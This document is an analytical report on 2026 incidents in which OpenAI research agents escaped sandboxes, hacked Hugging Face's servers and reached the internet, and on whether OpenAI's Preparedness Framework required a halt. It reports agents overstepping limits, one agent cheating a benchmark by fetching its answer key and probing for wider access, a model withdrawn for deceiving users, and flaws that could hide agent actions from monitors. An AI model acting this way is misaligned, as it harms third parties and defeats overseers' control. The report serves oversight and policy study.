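Although the material had gaps, there was too much of it to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report and allowed them only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings.

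So the figures of 1,200 and 700 have independent support, but OpenAI is the only source for its 27 June decision to let the run continue, the late discovery and the staged shutdown. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check it. OpenAI's decisions matter more than the agents' tactics to the question of when a developer should halt. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get, required by law if companies won't grant it.

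### Whether the research model reached Critical

Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development if a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether a model with tools can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is whether a model can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

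Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked three people who follow these policies whether the model met OpenAI's criteria for Critical. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the model met them. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that it did under "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

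The agents plainly found zero-days and built exploits for them without human direction. It is less clear whether these were "of all severity levels". Johnson himself suggested that the phrase might require something deeper, such as a flaw giving control of an operating system's kernel. Agents did use a kernel flaw inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, but it was not a zero-day, because it was already public and they adapted an existing exploit. The phrase could also mean only that the model isn't confined to minor flaws. The July exploits qualify on that reading, since several let the agents run their own commands on other people's servers.

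The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" contains three conditions. OpenAI has more or less conceded "hardened" by concluding in its technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The framework doesn't define "critical", but its examples of what could go wrong are attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face doesn't closely resemble any of these. The agents' takeover of an OpenAI cluster fits the list better, though the drafters probably didn't have that kind of case in mind. The first test fails on "many", because the zero-days that OpenAI describes were mostly in two places, the package service and Hugging Face's systems. The agents got into other services largely by using exposed credentials.

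The second test is difficult to apply because it depends on what counts as "novel strategies". Much of the attack was conventional: the agents picked up leaked credentials, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine. OpenAI writes that agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But the framework's examples of novelty include new zero-days and new methods of command-and-control, the channel through which an attacker instructs hijacked machines. The July agents had such zero-days, and they passed instructions to Hugging Face's servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said that advanced models could find "novel attack paths", which is difficult to reconcile with a claim that the strategy was old.

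OpenAI had set each agent a narrow task, and the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target. Nobody had given them even a high-level goal of attacking it. It would be strange to rate a model as less dangerous because it chose its own target, though a literal reader could say the test doesn't apply because a narrow task isn't a high-level goal.

A better objection is that the framework is about what a model can do, whereas here 700 agents worked together and reached points none could have reached alone. This objection has some force if the next user can afford to run only one agent. But OpenAI could afford tens of thousands, and so could a well-funded attacker who got hold of the model.

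Under the literal wording, the research model probably failed the first test and met the second. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, argued in July that OpenAI had to treat it as Critical. The framework's description of the danger, a model able to exploit "all software", supports the opposing view. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, had already remarked that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". If the threshold means a model that can break into almost anything, the July agents were well short of it. The text supports both readings, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group.

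OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question. A spokesperson promised a thorough review and a technical report, and on 28 July the company said it would take its findings to its internal safety group and a board committee under the framework. In early August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" at High. It is unclear whether that includes the research model, which carried out most of the attack. The technical report has chapters on security, alignment and repairs, but none on the rating.

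A rating might have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by 25 July. It would have mattered more for later models. OpenAI has treated the breach and the possible Critical rating of Astra as separate developments, but the technical report describes some overlap. On 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, used keys left by earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

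### Why the escape itself triggered nothing

The dispute over the Critical threshold is about what the model could do. The framework required no particular response to the model's escape from its sandbox. For each danger, it lists a capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards, and only reaching the capability threshold triggers a response. Sandboxes appear under the risks for High, where OpenAI warns that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". This describes the July incident rather well, but the framework includes it as a reason to take the High threshold seriously.

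Two of the framework's "research categories" come closer. Undermining Safeguards covers a model's ability and propensity to act against the safeguards placed on it, for example through deception or sabotage. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI promises to study both and develop tests for them. It lists only "potential" responses, which for these two categories are written documents, either a report on safeguards against misalignment or a safeguards case that accounts for the new behaviour.

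OpenAI's framework treats a danger as a "tracked category", with binding thresholds, only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An escape is not in itself a harm on that scale, so the framework covers it only as a possible step towards one.

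This rests on the sensible idea that a developer should act on a dangerous ability before it causes an accident. To do that, the developer has to measure the ability before exposing anyone to it. In July the measurement itself exposed people, because the agents broke out while taking ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of how capable the research model was.

The framework also had few requirements for models still in development. A High rating calls for security controls during development, but it calls for safeguards against misalignment only where there is "large-scale internal deployment". Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, and nobody meant to release it, so the requirement most relevant to what it did may not have applied.

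### "In conjunction with"

The sentence about sandboxes had already caused a dispute in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High for hacking under the framework. Critics, including Johnson, said OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards that High requires. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

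Those words are in the framework, but they open the sentence in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. Read literally, the table supports the critics. OpenAI's best defence is that column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and this risk arises only in an autonomous model, then the safeguard might reasonably be required only for such a model. But the framework treats long-range autonomy only as a research category and sets no threshold for it, so on OpenAI's reading the duty depends on a finding for which the company has published no test.

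The July agents worked for days without direction. Johnson said that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked what had happened to the safeguards. OpenAI's February argument doesn't help the company much here, though it could still rely on the term "large-scale".

### The model OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has also stopped using a model when no threshold required it to. On 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the breach, it disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn a different model from internal use. That model, which was for long-running tasks, had posted private results online. Transformer identified it as the model whose mathematical results had made news in May. An employee known online as Roon thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though doing so hurt its own research.

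That is fair, and it is evidence that a developer can halt work without a threshold that requires it. But OpenAI disclosed the posting at least ten weeks after it happened, so the posting occurred no later than about 11 May. By the end of that month, agents in the research model's training runs had also reached the internet. OpenAI withdrew the first model but continued training the research model. When halts are left to the developer's discretion, outsiders cannot tell why one escape led to a withdrawal and another did not. An OpenAI employee quoted anonymously by TIME, in a passage The Decoder reproduces, said that staff always try to patch such escapes but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

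### Replaying the breach

OpenAI's August rule responds to events by giving staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity, but it depends on an alert arriving. OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on the July tests, so in October it replayed the recorded activity through its newer system. In the replay, that system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to step in.

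This is encouraging, within limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also said in August that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the replay partly tested the monitoring on a case that had already been used to improve it.

It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counted from. According to its timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after that escape would have come more than three days before the secrets were extracted. The published figures fit better with a later escape, on the night of 9 July, when an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox got past the network controls.

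A replay also cannot show what people would have done with the warning. On 27 June an alert did reach staff, who correctly traced it to the test and the message board and let the run continue. Under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it if the alert counted as severe, but in late August OpenAI was still working out which behaviours counted as severe.

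## Astra, the first model OpenAI declared Critical, and the partial pause

OpenAI first promised in December 2023 to stop developing any model that reached Critical, but it had no model that it thought might qualify until August 2026. On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing the unreleased Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

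On 18 August OpenAI reported its two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model on 3 September. The rating came 25 days after the first warning and only two days before the release began.

### The rating and the release

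OpenAI published several test results to support the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, where it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and on a hardened operating system, where it went from an ordinary account to full control.

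OpenAI did not say which of its two tests for Critical the model had met. It wrote that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". That resembles the test about zero-day exploits, but OpenAI left out the phrase "of all severity levels" and referred to well-protected systems rather than critical ones. The published examples come from browsers and one operating system, so OpenAI interpreted "many" broadly if it considered them enough. Under an equally broad interpretation, it would have been hard to keep the July research model below Critical, since the best literal argument for doing so was that its zero-days were mostly in two places. OpenAI may have treated the two models differently because a browser flaw exposes far more machines than a flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

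To release Astra, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still succeeded, OpenAI also relies on separate detectors and restricts access, at first limiting the strongest hacking tools to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work by mistake.

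OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the July agents had done. The company planted tempting targets in the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test covers only one kind of temptation.

### What the halt clause requires

The duty to halt comes from a single table entry, which for hacking requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Specifying a safeguard only means writing down what it must be, so the halt can end before OpenAI has built or tested it. The matching entries for biological weapons and AI self-improvement require OpenAI to specify the security controls themselves, while the hacking entry requires only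 standards for them. The extra word "standards" may be a slip, but it makes the hacking entry slightly weaker.

The framework contains no Critical standard; its appendix lists security practices and example safeguards for High but nothing equivalent for Critical. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by meeting a standard it had not yet written. The framework also does not define "further development", which could mean work on the model concerned, on its successors or on every frontier model.

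A stricter part of the framework requires any system that reaches Critical to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks while development continues, which a safeguard that exists only on paper can't do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plain-language summary, mentions this requirement but not the halt. The fairest reading of the two provisions seems to be that OpenAI must stop until it has specified the safeguards, and may then continue only with adequate safeguards in place. This closes much of the gap, but OpenAI still decides what is adequate. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the document because its safeguard sections don't address the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

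OpenAI wrote in section 4.4 of the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. That update would have been the natural place to define the standard, but OpenAI had not published it when Astra arrived. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. However, it meant the company was writing its rules for Critical models during the same weeks that it had one waiting.

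The duty to halt begins when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had done so. If OpenAI merely forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards but does not mention a halt. By the time OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, it had written its new requirements, and the large run had been going again for four days. The clause may therefore never have required the company to stop anything. A developer that chooses when to make the rating can avoid having to halt by writing the standard first.

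### Who decides

Management makes these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

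OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The instruction is reasonable, but it steers the group towards a partial pause even where the table calls for a halt. In its three posts on Astra, the company writes "we" throughout and doesn't say what the group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision to restart.

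The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then make the change only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

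This provision covers the level of safeguards and does not mention the halt. But a lower Critical standard would be easier to specify, so a halt could end sooner. OpenAI did not invoke the provision in its posts on Astra. Rivals' conduct can also affect a release less visibly, because the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this.

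### What stopped and what continued

| Work | What OpenAI did in August | Position on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Stopped for two weeks | Continuing under stricter controls |
| Largest planned frontier RL run | Held back | Running again since 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Paused from 7 August until moved to more secure systems | Not stated |
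| Astra training and tests that met the controls | Continued | Continuing |
| Smaller experimental training runs | Continued in part | Some still on hold |
| Other research and customer products | Continued | Continuing |

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said staff would have to wait to restart until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, which partly answers the complaint that halts obstruct safety research.

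The July breach probably caused the two-week pause, and the clause on Critical models almost certainly did not. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in order to harden our training infrastructure". OpenAI has not given dates for the pause, but on 18 August it wrote of it in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

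The dates fit a little awkwardly with what OpenAI told reporters on 18 August. According to Fortune, the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had underscored the urgency. Both accounts can be true, since the remark was about safeguards and the dates concern a pause in training. But the remark plays down the breach, and anyone who relied on it would conclude that the August measures were purely a response to a capability threshold. The dates suggest that OpenAI stopped some of its training because its models had got out, when no published rule required it to.

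### The 30-minute rule and the cost of monitoring

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced on 18 August does respond to events. When there is a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is the important part, because staff who are unsure must stop, whereas usually somebody has to make the case for stopping.

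Since the alert may take another 30 minutes to arrive, up to an hour could pass between the monitors' first detection and a pause. That is much less than the 13 hours the July agents took to gain administrator-level access across Hugging Face's clusters, though a faster model might need less time. OpenAI's August description of the rule gives no condition for restarting a paused activity, and it doesn't specify when repeated alerts should stop more than that activity.

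By November OpenAI had automated part of the response, so that work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from a central service, Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the task. The monitor, which is itself a model, can also order a stop. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. OpenAI had this last protection running for frontier research and was extending it to the rest.

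None of this helps unless monitoring covers the work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that monitoring did not cover the model that escaped in July because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. The company now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

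OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a fifth of a computing cluster. Both overstate it, because RL uses computing power both for inference, when the model generates attempts, and for updating the model afterwards. If inference takes 60% of a run's computing power, monitoring at 20% adds 12% to the total.

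Even so, monitoring slows work for as long as it continues. On a fixed number of chips, inference that would take ten weeks without monitoring would take about twelve with it. Every ten weeks of such work would therefore be delayed by about as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. In the long run, the safeguards that let a developer continue may delay it more than the pause would.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

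There is a reasonable case that OpenAI complied. It began restricting work on Astra before it was sure of the rating. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and defining requirements amounts to specifying them. OpenAI went further than the clause requires for the largest run by waiting to restart it until the new requirements were in place.

A critic could say that OpenAI complied only in part. The clause calls for a halt to further development, with no exception for work in a secure environment, yet some Astra training continued. If Astra had already reached Critical by 6 August, that training broke the rule until OpenAI finished specifying its standards. The company wrote that it had defined the requirements over the weeks after the July breach, but it didn't say when it finished those for Critical models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether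 OpenAI violated the clause for a few weeks or not at all.

The record best supports the view that OpenAI used its own judgement in place of the clause. It did not mention a duty to halt in any of its three posts, and the two-week pause seems to have begun too early for the clause to have caused it. The company held back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, which the clause does not require. It sorted the rest of its work by how secure each environment was. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

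OpenAI probably kept its promise as written, but the promise requires very little. OpenAI's judgement was stricter than the clause in wanting working controls, though looser in letting much of the work continue. A developer under more commercial pressure could have written two pages of standards on 7 August, cited the same clause and continued all of its work.

OpenAI also judged for itself whether the largest run was ready. *Path to Astra* names no outside body that checked the safeguards before the restart. In November the company gave four outside groups access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, is due to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run. That check would have been much more useful in August, as a condition of restarting.

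### The missing successor to version 2

On 18 August OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and reporters described a full rewrite. By 4 December 2026 it had not published a successor to version 2, from April 2025, so the halt clause was unchanged. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 did not replace version 2. When OpenAI (2026) introduced that document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The company had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new version.

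Some of what a new version might contain has appeared separately. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This would be a much stronger rule than the halt clause, which lets work go on until a model reaches Critical, because each run would have to wait until someone had argued in writing that it was safe. However, OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The Insider reports that Control Room already requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent.

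In November the company went further and described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents pausing training and holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as steps the company takes when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is vaguer than the procedure in version 2. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer show its safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. OpenAI had not yet written that requirement into its own framework.

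## The September 2026 escape from an OpenAI training run and the eleven-day stop

On 20 September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training run meant to be offline. OpenAI stopped the run within hours and later paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. No test score had crossed a threshold, so this is the clearest case so far of a developer halting frontier work because of an escape.

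### What the agent did

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's incident report at length. The agent had to use clues to find information about a person who had written a blog post, and it could search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing relevant, it guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. It downloaded the test's questions and marking script from the stored copy and looked for the answer in them.

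That failed too, and the agent began probing the network. It found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot, and tested the connection by asking about the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four it asked for ways to reach more of the web.

Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones, which seems right. The July agents took over another company's servers, while this one sent questions to a service anybody can use. But its last four questions show that it already had some access and was looking for more.

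OpenAI's scoring had "already correctly penalised this behaviour", according to the incident report, so the agent earned no reward for escaping. The company classed the behaviour as misalignment and decided never to resume training that model. It planned a new run with further alignment work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A network patch would have closed the agent's escape route, but OpenAI evidently thought the model was also part of the problem.

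### The shutdown that failed

A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. But the automatic shutdown then failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert was acknowledged.

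The company already had a rule for this situation, the 30-minute rule of August, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes. If the September alert fell under that rule, the run went on for about five times as long as it should have. Business Today reports that the quick response let the team investigate while the run was still under way. That account is generous, because the run should have been paused after the first half hour of the investigation.

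Staff who expect a machine to stop a dangerous run may understandably assume that a run still going isn't dangerous. But staff had also acknowledged a genuine alert on 27 June and let the work continue. In both cases OpenAI had the information it needed but no reliable way to turn it into a decision.

### What the wider halt covered

OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to the rest of its most capable models' "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". "With tool-use" could limit all three activities or only inference. In its statement on the restart, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference. So pretraining may never have stopped, and customers probably kept their access.

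The usual figure of 11 days for the halt is also too simple. OpenAI said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which counts from the day of the escape. But it announced the wider pause on 25 September, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to that day too. If he is right, only one run was stopped for the first five days, and the wider halt lasted about six. The 11 days that IT之家 reports for the halt in training and evaluation of OpenAI's strongest models may therefore be nearly double the true length.

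### Disagreement about the cause

Business Standard, Rediff and TechSpot follow the incident report in connecting the pause with the escape of 20 September. Condon, who writes for the Associated Press, reports that a few hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get government data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The AI evaluator Transluce separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

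TechCrunch, reporting on OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence, linked the pause to a series of security incidents that included the chatbot episode. Anews reported that in the proposal OpenAI described the pause only as time for safety and security work, and complained that it had set the company back against competitors.

The incident report is the best evidence of why OpenAI stopped the run, because it identifies the assumption that had failed and gives that failure as the reason. The conditions for restarting also fit the escape, since they required OpenAI to confirm that the gap was closed and attack its own systems again. Neither condition would do much about agents that misuse internet access they are allowed to have. OpenAI published a batch of incident reports that Friday, which explains the timing that Condon noticed.

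Still, five days passed between the escape and the announcement, during which OpenAI was preparing to disclose a number of embarrassing incidents. The planned disclosure may have influenced how much work it stopped. If so, the case is weaker evidence of what a developer will do after an escape that is not about to become public.

### How the work restarted

OpenAI had said it would do more red-teaming before resuming, but not what result would be good enough. When it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI made repairs and restarted.

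OpenAI said, in the statement The Tribune quotes, that none of the escape routes its agents found was both trivial to use and possible to hide from monitoring. This is reassuring about easy, hidden escapes, but it doesn't rule out escapes that are difficult or that the monitors would detect. The monitors did detect the September escape while the run continued.

The red-teaming is also the best argument that the halt was worthwhile. OpenAI stopped because of one gap and found several more. If it had patched only the first, it would have kept training its strongest models with the others still open. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's machines. Brotli's maintainers have released a repaired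 version, so the halt also helped people with no connection to OpenAI.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could question that confidence beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified this.

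### A switch outside the research job

In November OpenAI made internet access an automatic reason to stop a run and introduced Control Room, the central service that must authorise a model's output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a shutdown mechanism inside each job is easy to break, because researchers run many kinds of job and keep changing the code. Control Room therefore acts on the inference engines, which are far fewer than the jobs and which every job must use to request output.

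The kill switch works even if the job doesn't respond to it. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's program may keep running, but the model produces no more output for it.

OpenAI's 35-second maximum starts when a person or a monitor orders the stop. If Control Room had existed in September and the monitor had ordered the stop when it sent its alert, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes of the escape instead of after roughly two hours and 50 minutes. Nearly all of the improvement comes from not waiting for a person to decide, so a switch that took five minutes would have been almost as good. The agent might still have had time to send all its questions within 16 minutes.

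Cutting off a model's output also can't reverse what the model has already done, or stop a program it has started on somebody else's computer. Nor would it affect a copy of the model running outside the system, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models run that way. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second figure, and has not said how often it has used the switch or how many of those stops were false alarms. Researchers who keep losing work to false alarms will press for a less sensitive monitor.

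### Staged reviews and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 18 November, OpenAI described staged safety reviews. During research, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once staff start using the model, because they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

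Under such a review, a model stays at its current stage until the company has enough evidence to advance it. However, the July and September escapes happened during research, before a model would have reached the first review.

In late September OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model had done worse than Astra on two kinds of alignment test. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that this was not one of the models whose training it had paused the week before.

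In this case, a comparison with the previous model triggered the halt. Such a rule is easy to apply because nobody has to decide how much deception is too much, but it would allow any model that was no worse than a bad predecessor. The halt was also narrow, since OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for more RL and for later versions of GPT-6.

Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Companies often cancel products that customers would dislike, so the case is only limited evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers badly wanted.

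### Requiring a safety case before a run continues

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI proposed in late September, applies a similar demand to the research stage, where both escapes took place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and counted training as development. OpenAI's version would require documentation of this kind before any frontier RL run could continue.

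The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what a developer would have to cover:

- **Alignment:** The developer checks its training tasks for ways to cheat, penalises models that exploit them, and tracks whether a model can tell when it is being tested. Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its thoughts.
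- **Containment:** Models from the current run attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure behind them and every service the new model could touch, including any stored copy of the web.
- **Monitoring:** A live system alerts someone on call and pauses the affected run automatically. The developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run, and staff could dissent in writing. Since the September halt, OpenAI has made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई ने फिर शुरू की अपने मॉडल की ट्रेनिंग*.

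The proposal requires a run to have a safety case, so a run stops if people don't know whether it is safe. Without that requirement, the run could continue until an incident stopped it.

| Situation | Only an incident stops the run | The run needs a valid safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried to break the sandbox | Continues | Waits |
| An assumption about containment proves false, but no harm follows | Continues, unless the rule counts this as an incident | Stops until someone repairs the argument |
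| A model escapes and nobody notices | Continues | Continues |

The September halt already worked partly in this way. OpenAI's safety case for the run rested on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the company stopped the run without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

The safety case's second assumption, as OpenAI quoted it, was that monitoring would detect an escape. That assumption held, but detection did little good for two and a half hours, since detecting an escape does not ensure that somebody stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model escapes in 1 run in 100 and that monitors miss a tenth of escapes. An undetected escape then happens in 1 run in 1,000. If staff also fail to act promptly on half the escapes they detect, an escape is either missed or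 not acted on promptly in about 1 run in 180. A safety case that left out the staff's response would therefore understate the risk by a factor of more than five.

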